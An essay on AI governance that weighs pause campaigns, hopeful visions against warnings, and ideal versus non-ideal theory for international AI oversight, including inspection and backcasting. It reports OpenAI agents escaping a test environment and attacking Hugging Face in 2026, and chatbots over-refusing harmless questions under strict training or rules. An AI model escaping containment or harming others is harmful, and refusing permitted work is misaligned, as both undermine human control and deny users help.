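Some critics go further and suspect regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to keep competitors out. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. Amodei wants his law to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves the threshold to a regulator, and a low one could hurt small companies. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge. He argues that capture normally happens slowly and behind closed doors, and that businesses lose influence over an issue as the public comes to care about it. By late 2026 the public did care about AI, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported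 by NDTV, 73% of Americans said technology companies had done too little to prevent harm to society.

All four explanations are probably partly true, and the events happened too close together to separate their effects. Between June and November 2026, progress sped up, agents caused damage, employees protested and Anthropic prepared its share sale. The two changes that Amodei names best explain the timing of the shift, but he is describing his own motives, and a chief executive whose company was preparing to sell shares would be unlikely to give money as his reason.

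### Was a slowdown ever impossible?

Ng said that laboratories couldn't bring about a moratorium without governments, and nothing that happened in 2026 refutes this. Most laboratories still haven't stopped, and those that favour a slowdown now ask for a law. If OpenAI and Anthropic did what they say they did, their actions count against the broader belief that competition would never let a leading company slow down voluntarily.

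Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. All three are reasons not to want a halt. Only the first bears much on feasibility, since a halt would fail if China carried on, and he doesn't argue there that China could not stop. Similarly, Trump's refusal makes a slowdown improbable, but he is one of the few people who could help bring one about. Readers who hear that a halt is infeasible may give up on it without noticing that several of the people who say so could help make it feasible but don't want to.

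People who want a complete halt may also regard the new proposals as a defeat. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic, by racing to set a good example, also leads others to race. On his view, the industry could adopt a milder version of the campaigners' demand while still doing what they wanted to prevent.

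A slowdown can at least be partial. A company can delay one stage of training by six weeks, and a government can then lengthen the delay or extend it to other companies. This makes a slowdown easier to work towards gradually than a world monopoly on AI, which brings little benefit until it is complete. But if the most careful company slows down and a careless one takes the lead, the world could be worse off than if neither had slowed. Developers in an assurance game would also need to believe that their rivals were slowing down, which is hard when nobody outside a company can check its training dates.

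The campaign shows that an idea widely dismissed as unrealistic can keep its supporters for three years and win partial endorsement from powerful people. It is much weaker evidence about whether such ideas usually motivate people. The slowdown is in the news because it gained ground, while proposals that led nowhere are easy to forget. There is also no record of people who read the 2023 letter, decided that it was hopeless and turned to other work. A more modest letter asking only for outside evaluators might have brought them into the laboratories two years earlier.

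A fairer test would begin with proposals that experts called unlikely before anyone knew their outcomes. In 2024, members of the Delphi panel doubted that governments would severely restrict larger models in the next few years, or that robust global governance would exist by 2030. They have been right so far about the restrictions, even though the heads of the companies that build such models now say they want to slow down. In 2030, researchers could ask the same panel members which of these policies they had worked for in the meantime, and whether they had thought there was any chance of success.

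## Do attractive visions of a future with AI move people more than warnings?

The calls for a pause and a prohibition rested mainly on warnings about what AI might do. Some members of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, think warning people of catastrophe is the best way to get them to act on AI. If they are right, people who work on ideals of AI governance would do more good by writing warnings, even if their ideals are attainable.

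Gillis acknowledges that warnings of extinction appeal to self-interest and require little agreement about values. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, also notes that people agree more easily about disaster than about flourishing.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about the benefits of AI, Dario Amodei gave another reason for focusing on its risks, as he usually did. He thought market forces would probably bring many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices could greatly change the risks. If so, campaigners make more difference by working on the risks, however attractive the benefits are.

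Warnings also suit the public mood. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which reports a poll of American voters, found more concern than excitement about AI in every group. Even hopeful stories about AI can worry people. For *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), Cave and colleagues asked people in Britain about eight common stories, half of them hopeful, such as longer lives and freedom from work. A strong majority of the eight caused more concern than excitement, so at least one of the hopeful ones must have.

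However, a warning can fail to motivate people for the same reason an unreachable ideal can. Someone who thinks a catastrophe will happen whatever she does has no more reason to act than someone who thinks a treaty is impossible. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. After the event, respondents' median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

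The event seems to have changed newcomers' minds, although people who go to such a talk aren't typical. But the survey measured what people believed rather than what they did, and believing that the risk is 70% could lead one person to campaign and another to despair.

### Gillis's examples of inspiring visions

Surveys of people's ideal societies lend some support to Gillis's reply that different things inspire different people. Most participants in Australia, China, Britain and the United States described one of four kinds of utopia: modern and green, primitive, futuristic or religious. A vision that excites people who want a futuristic utopia could easily fail to appeal to the others.

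His examples are weaker evidence. He quotes a passage from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) about how much better human life could become. But most of the book is about the risk of human extinction, so readers moved by it may have responded to the warning, the vision or both.

Gillis also mentions Silicon Valley founders, who often say that a grander future inspires them, and Elon Musk, who names SpaceX craft after science fiction. We mostly hear about the inspirations of founders who succeeded. Others may have had the same dreams and achieved nothing, and many founders also hoped to become rich. Even if the dreams did help, they moved people to build technology, and it is harder to inspire someone to spend years drafting inspection rules.

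Gillis's last example is a speech in which Al Gore described a planetary information network that would bring economic progress, stronger democracies and better health care. Gillis thinks such a vision can make a politician seem engaging and forward-looking. That may be true, but an audience can like a speaker without doing anything he asks. Gore had also sponsored a law to fund computer networks several years before the speech, so it can't explain his own efforts.

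These examples show that some people enjoy visions and say the visions inspired them. To find out whether visions move more people than warnings do, researchers would have to give similar groups of people different messages and compare what each group did.

### Hopeful and alarming messages about AI

Few experiments have compared attractive visions of AI with warnings about it. The closest is a survey experiment with 1,200 Americans, run for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Participants were randomly assigned to four groups, three of which each read a different article explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping human control. One article focused on the danger, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group served as a comparison.

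| Outcome | Effect of the articles | What seemed to drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk from AI | Fear article highest, then mixed, then hopeful | Fear raised it, but the fear article was less credible |
| Support for a federal regulator | All three raised it, with no significant difference between them | Fear, and belief that regulation would work |
| Support for a six-month pause | Fear article had the strongest effect | Fear raised it and hope lowered it |
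| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Fear and hopeful articles both raised it slightly | Strong feelings of either kind |

Warnings therefore did better at raising alarm and winning support for a pause, but not at winning support for regulation. For regulation, believing the rules would work seemed to matter even more than fear, which fits the idea that people need to think action will make a difference. Since most American voters are already worried about AI, campaigners might now gain more by showing that a rule would work than by making people more afraid.

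But the hopeful article described ways to reduce a danger rather than an ideal future, so the experiment compared alarm with reassurance. That may be why hope lowered support for a pause, since readers who think others are already dealing with a problem have less reason to want an emergency measure. An ideal of AI governance might have a different effect, because it would describe something nobody has built yet.

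The student who ran the experiment also advised caution because it tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. Participants read only one article of each kind, so a difference other than emotional tone could explain the results. The experiment also measured only what participants said they supported or intended to do, not what they actually did.

Other researchers have compared different kinds of warning. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot relate the end of humanity to anything in their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, the team recommended talking about closer harms. The Centre for Future Generations' summary, *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, singles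 out risks to jobs and children.

If this is right, it undermines part of the case for warning of extinction. Extinction threatens everyone's interests, but a parent may find it easier to worry about a chatbot her son uses every evening. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so an independent test would be useful. Their advice also raises a problem for campaigners mainly concerned about extinction, because people who join a campaign to protect jobs may leave once the jobs seem safe.

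One way around this is to start with familiar harms and work up to distant ones. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. A message in favour of safety rules appealed to all four groups when it began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, before turning to possible catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to show how many voters would respond the same way, but the order makes sense because listeners who have just heard about a real escape may find a larger one easier to imagine.

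In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, reported in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about the harm AI already does. This is evidence against some critics' worry that talk of extinction distracts people from current harms. It doesn't settle whether such talk distracts governments and funders, who have to divide limited time and money.

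*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a climate study, compares good and bad futures more directly. Its 1,654 participants reacted to one future in which society acted on climate change and one in which it didn't. People who felt more positive about the good future were more likely to support climate policy, and people who felt more positive about the bad one were less likely to. The first link was stronger, with a coefficient of 0.62 compared with −0.22. People who thought the good future was more likely also supported climate policy more, even after the researchers accounted for participants' feelings about that future.

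This fits the motivational objection, but the direction of cause is unclear. People who already support climate policy probably like the future it is meant to bring about and see that future as more achievable than others do. The study also found more support among people who thought the bad future was likely, so both hope and fear may be associated with support for action.

No one seems to have run the experiment that would settle this question for AI governance. It would compare a vision of good AI institutions with a warning and record what people did in the following months.

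### Which utopias do people like?

People presumably have to like a vision before it can motivate them. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes an informal poll on this. He collected descriptions of utopias from existing writing, added some of his own, and used an online recruitment service to ask several hundred people to rate them on a five-point scale.

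None of the utopias averaged as high as 4. The best-rated one resembled the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a society where people are free to form whatever communities they like. In Karnofsky's version, people could do anything that didn't interfere with others, and technology had made everyone rich enough to afford what they wanted. A utopia centred on government did very badly, which surprised Karnofsky because most participants were on the political left.

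Gillis takes the poll as a sign that people dislike utopias that leave no room for different ways of life. One of his readers suggested instead that people may like freedom mainly when they also have the money to enjoy it. A version of the free society that didn't mention happiness or wealth came third, and the others in the top five all emphasised an end to scarcity.

People rated single features of a utopia much higher than descriptions of whole societies. Karnofsky reports in *Visualizing Utopia* that "no one goes hungry", an absence of violent conflict, and an end to discrimination by race or gender each received an average rating of 4.5 or more. A longer description gives each reader more to object to. If a utopia had ten features and each appealed to a different, randomly chosen 90% of people, only about 35% would like all ten. An advocate might therefore win more support for one feature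 of an ideal, such as outside tests before any powerful AI is released, than for a complete constitution.

The poll can't show whether anyone would work for these worlds. Nearly everyone wants hunger to end, but many give nothing to prevent it. Participants didn't say how likely each utopia was, whether they could help bring it about, or what they would give up for it. In the experiments described earlier, people who liked a high-tech city were hardly more willing to act than people who didn't.

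Average ratings can also hide the people a movement depends on. Suppose 10% of people rate a utopia 5 and everyone else rates it 2. Its average is only 2.3, but it might attract more volunteers than a utopia that everyone rates 3. This supports Gillis's point that a vision can be useful even if it doesn't move most people.

### Does every detailed vision look strange?

Karnofsky thinks descriptions of utopia tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because it is hard to describe many ways of life at once, and alien because readers miss things they value about the present. An author can avoid these problems by staying abstract and emphasising freedom, but then readers have little to picture.

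The reader who compared our world to the Middle Ages thought AI made the problem unavoidable. Even on modest assumptions, he argued, advanced AI would end most employment, lengthen lives, allow constant surveillance and make everyone much richer. A society with all four changes would be unfamiliar even without digital people or settlements in space. Some visions go much further. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* covers a type in which humanity negotiates with superintelligent AI systems and accepts a limited share of the universe in return for survival.

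Gillis first replied that near-future ideals, such as those about work, need not be so strange. His critic agreed, but said that policy researchers already study questions like how a company's board can serve the common interest. He thought ideal governance researchers would have to look further ahead to contribute something new, and that even ordinary topics would then become odd. Researchers studying the future of work might have to consider whether digital workers should have legal rights. He feared that hostile journalists would use such ideas to discredit the whole field and put off possible collaborators. People who ask how to prevent an arms race don't have this problem, because they don't have to describe the world that follows.

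Gillis conceded that he had underestimated the problem, though he still suspected they disagreed slightly about its extent. He also thought people working on ideal governance could make a distinct near-term contribution by asking which values an institution should serve. This seems a reasonable answer to the claim that near-term ideals add nothing. If researchers already do this work under another name, that is a reason to drop the label, but people can still use the ideals.

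The critic has a stronger case about the far future, but warnings can sound strange too. Many people find the idea that AI might kill everyone bizarre when they first hear it. The focus groups suggest that campaigners can make it sound less bizarre by connecting it to an incident that has already happened. Someone describing an ideal could likewise connect it to something that already exists. A world inspectorate for AI, for example, sounds less strange to a reader who has just learned that inspectors already visit nuclear plants.

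Karnofsky offers another reason not to give up. He argues that someone from 300 years ago would find much of modern life horrifying, but might have accepted it after living through the changes one at a time. He therefore thinks people are right to resist a sudden leap into a very different world, but that their resistance doesn't show that world would be bad. An advocate who took this seriously would describe the next few changes in detail and leave the distant result vague.

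*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* proposes "viatopia", a good intermediate stage from which humanity could work out where to go next. Just as a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still see that an education will keep her options open, people can aim for viatopia without agreeing on a final destination. Viatopia is probably less embarrassing to defend than a plan for the galaxy, but it may also be less inspiring, since people would be working towards a position from which others will choose the destination.

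### What do the visions ask people to do?

Even a vision that people like and take seriously may give them nothing to do. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts by people with very different views of AI. One is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity. Another is a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who expects technology and free markets to solve every material problem. The third is from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants technology to serve marginalised communities.

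Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a future with faster cures, less poverty and stronger democracies. In the Better Futures essays, William MacAskill of Forethought argues that avoiding catastrophe isn't enough, because humanity could survive and still fall far short of the best future it could achieve.

| Text | Future it presents | What it asks for | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
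| MIRI | Extinction | An "off switch" and a halt or strict limits on AI | Governments acting together |
| Andreessen | Growing abundance | Faster building and little regulation | Entrepreneurs, with governments out of the way |
| DAIR | Technology that serves marginalised people | Refusal of harmful systems, and a paid role for communities in research | Researchers and communities |
| Amodei | Cures, growth and democracy | A lead for democracies in AI, and wide sharing of its benefits | Companies and democratic governments |
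| Better Futures | Much more than survival | Treaties and promises to share benefits | Mainly governments |

Most of this work is for governments, companies or specialists. DAIR comes closest to giving ordinary people something to do, but its text is a research philosophy, mostly about how to run research projects. In the experiments with the green city, people were more willing to act partly because they thought people like them could help. Advocates of any of these visions could try to create the same belief, for example by asking readers to press their representatives for a particular law.

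Oldenburg and Papyshev object that all three texts treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy, which makes other policies harder to see. The criticism seems fair to Andreessen, who allows only one route to prosperity. It is less fair to MIRI, because a warning that includes a way to prevent the disaster treats the future as open, and readers need that information to do more than despair. The comparison also uses only one text from each camp and doesn't measure how readers responded.

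*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds that most visions describe a stable final world but not the dangerous period before it, when AI is improving quickly and nobody has settled who will hold power. The overview claims that a clear vision can help people who find constant talk of catastrophe paralysing, though it offers no evidence for this. By its own account, most visions leave out the transition, which is the part people could act on. A reader who doesn't know how to get through the transition may admire the vision but do nothing.

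The Better Futures essays offer a reason for working on ideals that doesn't depend on motivation. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and survivors will probably achieve a future worth only 10. The expected value is 8. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise it to 10, while doubling the value of that future would raise it to 16. These figures are invented, and doubling the value might be much harder than reducing the risk. But they show why warnings can't entirely replace ideals, since people who prevent extinction still have to decide what kind of world to build.

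### Do companies' visions serve to speed up AI?

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that the AI company leaders Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk typically talk about cured diseases, abundant energy, better education and less work. It supports these goals but points out that they leave out who will govern. Wealth also can't give everyone high status, because people gain status only relative to others.

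Critics say such visions help companies build AI faster and resist regulation. Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology companies, openly uses his manifesto this way, presenting regulators as obstacles and dismissing critics as "Luddites" or "communists". Oldenburg and Papyshev see the same outlook in President Trump's 2025 order on AI, which treats regulation as a possible threat to American leadership. They say this outlook suits companies that lobby against rules, but acknowledge that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers. Trump may have wanted less regulation for other reasons and found the vision convenient.

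In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that he had avoided dwelling on AI's benefits partly because AI company heads who do so can sound like propagandists. He still thought people needed hope as well as fear. But the essay also urged democracies to stay ahead of their rivals in AI, which gives American companies a reason to move quickly.

A promise of great benefits doesn't always favour speed, though. If AI would cure a disease that kills a million people a year, a year's delay would mean a million more deaths. But if the delay also reduced by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people, it would save 80 million lives on average. People can use the cure to argue against any delay if they leave out the risk, but the promised benefits can also support caution, because people with so much to gain should be careful not to lose it. This is close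 to Dafoe's argument for cooperation.

Amodei has used both arguments. In 2024 he described how quickly AI might cure diseases, and in 2026 he asked Congress for a law that could hold back the most capable systems. A company that wanted only to avoid regulation would have little reason to ask for such a law, unless it expected the law to hurt its competitors more.

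## How can a distant ideal guide AI policy now?

An official drafting an AI rule this year may see no use in a picture of how the world should look in fifty years. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen makes a similar case in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), arguing that people who want to reduce injustice should compare the options they have, and that they can do this without a theory of a perfectly just society.

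International oversight of advanced AI is a good test of his view. Suppose the ideal is a body that could detect any company or government building a dangerous AI system and make the builders stop or fix it. Nothing like it exists, and only about a quarter of the experts on the European Delphi panel thought robust global governance was likely by 2030. Does the ideal change what the official should do now?

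### Could policy do without ideals?

Sen claims that an ideal is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing real options. His comparison with mountains was meant to show that people can recognise injustices such as torture and famine without one. Having an ideal isn't enough either, because describing it doesn't tell us how to measure distance from it. One country's AI inspectors might see very little, while another's see everything but can't punish anyone. Both countries fall short of ideal oversight, but the ideal alone doesn't settle which is further from it.

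Some of Sen's critics grant part of this. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, accepts that people choosing between real alternatives need only rank them from less to more just. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) denies that ideals are redundant, but agrees that theorists should prioritize working out how to make societies more just.

Valentini, in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, replies that Sen's examples are too easy, since condemning torture takes no theory, ideal or otherwise. People turn to theory for harder comparisons, such as whether a society that arbitrarily arrests some of its citizens is more unjust than one that leaves some of them destitute. Rawls's ideal helps because it ranks basic liberties ahead of income. An AI official might similarly have to choose between a strict inspectorate that answers only to the president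 and a weaker one that answers to parliament. She would need to know how much public control matters compared with safety, and thinking about ideal oversight is one way to find out.

However, if she chose her ideal because it best combines safety and public control, she could use those two values to compare the inspectorates directly. The ideal would then be redundant, as Sen says. It is useful only if she can learn something from it that she can't learn from the values, such as how today's choice affects what she can do later.

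Researchers who study AI have taken up the non-ideal approach. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) criticise a common way of making algorithms fair. Computer scientists describe a fair world, translate it into a statistical measure, such as equal acceptance rates for men and women, and adjust the algorithm to close any gap in that measure. Fazelpour and Lipton consider this a small-scale version of ideal theory.

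Basing policy on the gap between reality and an ideal can go wrong because the cause of a gap can't be inferred from its size. Lipton and two colleagues had earlier studied this problem with admissions data from a graduate programme in computer science. They examined a kind of algorithm that must accept men and women at equal rates without using an applicant's gender. It does so by favouring applicants in subfields that more women choose, such as human-computer interaction. This helps women where they are already well represented, and penalises women who apply to male-dominated subfields such as machine learning.

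Fazelpour and Lipton would begin with an injustice that people complain about, find out what causes it, and ask who is responsible for changing it. Someone applying this approach to AI oversight might start with the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and ask how they escaped their test environment and who could have stopped them sooner. That person would probably recommend better containment and faster incident reporting long before considering a world inspectorate.

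Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, finds a similar approach in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Chatbot developers ask people, or another AI model, which of two answers is better, train the chatbot towards the preferred answers, and fix failures as they appear. They usually do this without starting from a theory of perfect justice, and Pattison argues that chatbots have improved steadily this way. On this view, people can start reducing injustice without knowing what perfect justice is, just as someone in a deep pit with many ways out can start climbing without knowing where the highest mountain is.

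Mistakes in policy do more damage than mistakes in chatbot training, because a developer can retrain a model within months, while a government may have to live with a treaty or an agency for decades. Even in training, avoiding harm is an incomplete guide. Pattison notes that models trained too long to avoid harm stop answering questions, because a refusal is almost always harmless. Someone also has to know what a good answer looks like. Pattison expects that ideals may become useful again for long-term planning and for alignment across cultures, both of which international oversight needs.

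### Comparing real policies with perfect ones

In *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025), Zhang objects to how policymakers use ideals. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised colleagues who compared a real market with a perfect one and concluded that the real one was inefficient if the two differed. He called this the nirvana approach and identified three fallacies in it, all of which Zhang finds in AI policy.

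In the "grass is always greener" fallacy, people see the faults of one arrangement and assume the alternative is better. For example, they point out that AI systems make mistakes and conclude that a human should check every decision, without asking whether humans would decide better. They may also assume that governments will control AI better than profit-seeking companies, although officials often know less about the technology and react more slowly.

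People commit the "free lunch" fallacy when they ignore a policy's downsides. Zhang's example is Article 4 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which lists so many kinds of illegal output that Zhang reads it as demanding zero risk. A company that fears punishment for any mistake will make its chatbot refuse harmless questions too, so users lose answers they wanted.

The "people could be different" fallacy is to judge reality against a world where people behave perfectly. Some researchers want to give language models a legal duty to tell the truth. Zhang objects that the models learn from what people write, and people have always spoken carelessly. Similarly, some policies would require AI systems to explain their decisions more fully than human judges or managers can explain theirs.

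These warnings are useful, but they also apply to opponents of regulation. Zhang claims that companies under enough market pressure will keep making their systems safer voluntarily. Governments' weaknesses don't show this, just as companies' weaknesses don't show that governments would do better. It can also be reasonable to expect more of a chatbot than of a person, because one chatbot can repeat the same mistake to millions of people.

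People commit these fallacies when they treat an ideal as an available option, not merely by having one. An advocate of international oversight can avoid them by describing the inspectorate that governments would really set up, which might have too few staff and some members who cheat. She can then add up its costs and compare it with what would happen without it.

### When small improvements lead the wrong way

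A. John Simmons replied to Sen that climbers who always go up may end up on the wrong hill. The philosopher Jacob Barrett, whom Pattison quotes, describes two ways this can happen in politics.

Reforms that are sensible on their own can do harm in combination. For example, one rule might require AI companies to publish every dangerous capability they discover, and another might exempt small developers from safety tests. With both rules in force, developers exempt from testing would learn which dangerous capabilities are possible.

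An early reform can also obstruct a later one. Suppose a government could set up a national testing scheme quickly by promising companies to keep all results secret. The scheme finds more faults every year, so it always compares well with the year before. But its laws and working methods come to depend on secrecy. When a rival state offers mutual inspections, the government is not allowed to share any results. A more open scheme might have started more slowly but made an agreement easier to reach.

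Suppose the secret scheme does 5 units of good, the open one does 4, and international oversight would do 40. The open scheme is better if it raises the chance of international oversight by over 2.5 percentage points more than the secret one does. If international oversight is impossible whatever the government does, the secret scheme is better. To choose the right national scheme, an official therefore has to know something about the ideal's value and how her choice affects its chances.

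Rawls thought that policies for an imperfect world should be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, Simmons understands "effective" to mean that a policy helps society reach full justice in the end. A policy that relieves one injustice can fail that standard if it blocks the way to full justice.

This standard is hard to meet when the way to the ideal is unclear. *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) explains the resulting dilemma, which the philosopher Gerald Gaus called "The Choice": people have to choose between fairly certain local improvements and the pursuit of an ideal. Gaus also doubts that a society can identify its ideal, because people who think alike notice few alternatives, while a diverse group notices more but disagrees about what to look for. The United States and China together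 might spot more dangers in AI than either would alone, but they would probably disagree about what a good outcome is.

The Choice is easier when a local improvement leaves later options open. An official can ask which future agreements a reform would make harder without having a full blueprint. Even a rough idea of international oversight shows that inspectors will need to share results, which is a reason to avoid the secret scheme or at least set an end date for the secrecy.

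### When getting closer makes things worse

Even if people know which ideal they want to reach, a step towards it isn't always an improvement. This is the problem of second best that Estlund warned about, and it comes from a theorem that the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956. When one condition of the best outcome remains unmet, meeting as many of the others as possible doesn't necessarily lead to the best result still available.

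*Assessing Ideal Theories* (Wiens, 2015) explains the theorem with an economy that produces only apples, bananas and coconuts. In an efficient market, the price of each good equals the cost of producing one more unit. A pound of apples costs 3 dollars to produce and a pound of bananas costs 1 dollar, and both sell at cost. A monopolist sells coconuts for 3 dollars, although producing another one costs only 1.50 dollars, so people buy too few.

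When the coconut market is inefficient, a tax on apples could leave people better off overall, even though it would break another condition of an efficient market. Suppose many people buy apples only because coconuts are so expensive. The tax could then lead them to buy more coconuts.

An AI rule that binds only careful developers can have a similar problem. In an invented example, a careful developer and a careless one race to build the first very powerful system. The careful one has a 70% chance of finishing first, and its system would carry a 10% risk of disaster, compared with 30% for its rival's. A strict safety rule would reduce the risk to 5% for anyone who obeys it, but if only the careful developer obeys, the extra work cuts its chance of finishing first to 40%.

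| Situation | Chance that the careful developer is first | Risk if the careful developer is first | Risk if the careless one is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 70% | 10% | 30% | 16% |
| Only the careful developer obeys | 40% | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| Both obey | 70% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The ideal, in which both developers obey the rule, is by far the safest outcome. But if only the careful developer obeys, the risk is higher than with no rule, because the careless developer is now more likely to finish first. This result depends on how much the rule slows the careful developer down. If the careful developer still had more than a 56% chance of finishing first, the rule would reduce the overall risk even though its rival ignored it. A lawmaker who can't bind everyone should therefore look for rules that make careful developers safer without slowing them down much.

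Philosophers often use the theorem to argue that ideals are poor guides whenever their background assumptions are false, for example when people are less fair-minded than Rawls supposed. Wiens argues that this misreads the theorem, which applies when one of the ideal's own requirements is unmet, whatever the reason. It therefore doesn't count against aiming at an ideal that people can fully reach. But it undermines a common defence of ideals they can't reach, that coming as close as possible is always the best alternative. Anyone who relies on that defence has to study how the halfway arrangements would work and compare them with the present.

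Wiens (2014) argued that ideals should not guide reform, although they may inspire it. This is almost the reverse of the motivational objection, because it suggests that an ideal might energise people but send them in the wrong direction. In *Against Ideal Guidance, Again*, Wiens (2022) accepted most of Eva Erman and Niklas Möller's criticisms of one of his arguments. He now claims that ideals are uninformative for certain practical purposes, but leaves open that they may be informative for others.

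The theorem shows that partial progress can do harm, not that it usually does. In special cases that economists call separable, meeting the remaining conditions is still the best policy. The rough lesson for AI governance is to start with the parts of an ideal that are valuable without the rest. For example, a test for whether a model can attack computer networks is useful to a government even if no other country uses it. By contrast, a ban on training powerful models is worth far less, and could even do harm, if one large state ignores it.

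### Working backwards from international oversight

One method for finding such parts is backcasting, a term the Canadian researcher John Robinson introduced in 1982 in work on energy policy. Planners start with a future they want, rather than with present trends as a forecaster would, and ask what would have to be in place for it to exist. They keep working backward until they reach something people could do now. Like mental contrasting, backcasting has people picture the goal and then look at the obstacles, but it also puts the obstacles in order.

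Gillis suggests a division of labour in which theorists describe an ideal and others turn it into a plan. This works only if the planners report back to the theorists. If the planners find that no inspector could check compliance with a proposed limit, the theorists need to know before they recommend it again.

For international oversight, the aim is to know whether anyone is building a dangerous AI system and to be able to make them stop or fix it. That requires at least five things:

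| Condition | What it would take | Who could begin |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the work | Records of large data centres and their users | Each government, on its own territory |
| Judging the danger | Tests that rival states trust | Any government or group of scientists |
| Inspecting | A right of entry, and methods that protect secrets | Each government at home, then pairs of states |
| Responding | Agreed consequences for violations | Several states together |
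| Including everyone who matters | Membership of all leading AI powers, or ways to keep outsiders from profiting | The leading AI powers |

Records, tests and domestic inspections have some value wherever a government introduces them. Penalties and membership depend much more on what other states do. It therefore makes sense to start with the first three while diplomats find out whether the other two are possible.

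An interim target should show whether one of the harder conditions can be met. Inspection is a good choice because trust depends on it. In Katzke and Futerman's example, holding back makes sense for the United States only if it is at least 90% sure that China will do the same. We can work out how good inspectors would have to be to provide that much confidence.

Suppose a state initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is complying. Inspectors visit and find nothing. If they detect a share *d* of all violations and never raise a false alarm, the chance that the rival is complying becomes:

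*0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − d))*

Inspectors who catch 80% of violations raise the state's confidence from 50% to about 83%. The state needs 90%, so they would have to catch about 89% of violations. If the state started at 30% confidence, they would have to catch about 95%.

Governments could turn this into a target. For example, two rival states might aim to hold a trial by the end of 2029 in which each stages 100 violations at its own data centres and the other's inspectors find at least 90. Governments could miss this target and still keep the larger aim, as with Sweden's interim targets for road deaths. The trial wouldn't require either state to limit its AI development, so they would be committing to much less than under a treaty. But spies and cheats don't behave like people staging a test, so a good result would show only that the methods can work.

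A government could begin now by requiring the largest data centres on its territory to register and keep records of major training runs. Its inspectors could then practise on staged violations and publish how many they caught. Even if no other state joined, the government would know where companies were training powerful systems and could investigate more quickly when an AI agent escaped.

To check whether the step is worth taking without the ideal, the official can use the earlier formula for a campaign's net benefit and assume that the step doesn't raise the chance of full success. If the net benefit is still positive, she doesn't need to be optimistic about international oversight. She also needs to consider the problem of second best, because if registration is so burdensome that developers move to a country without inspectors, she could end up knowing less than before. She should therefore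 keep the requirements light at first and apply them to every data centre above a certain size, including those of careless companies.

A government that had never thought about international oversight might introduce the same register after an accident. But an official with the ideal in mind will design the details differently, choosing records that foreign inspectors could read, looking for ways to inspect without exposing trade secrets, and publishing the inspectors' success rate. These features may be easy to include now but much harder to add later. In this example, Sen is right that the official could recognise an improvement without an ideal, though Simmons is also right that having one might lead her to choose a different improvement.

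### Changing the ideal along the way

Sen also complains that ideals are too rigid, because people who have worked out what perfect justice requires can't easily revise their answer when they run into difficulties. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whose book *The Imperative of Integration* (2010) is a main source for Fazelpour and Lipton, offers one way to avoid this. As they explain, most ideal theorists use an ideal to judge the facts but don't let the facts count against the ideal. Anderson treats an ideal as a hypothesis about how to solve a problem. If people try it and the problem remains, they should revise the ideal.

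For example, some people argue that an ideal society would ignore race, so governments should end affirmative action now. Under Anderson's approach, they would have to show that ignoring race reduces the disadvantages that racism has caused.

The ideal of international oversight also includes the hypothesis that states will race less if they can check on one another. If the great powers are in a prisoner's dilemma, that hypothesis is wrong, and working only on better inspection would be a mistake.

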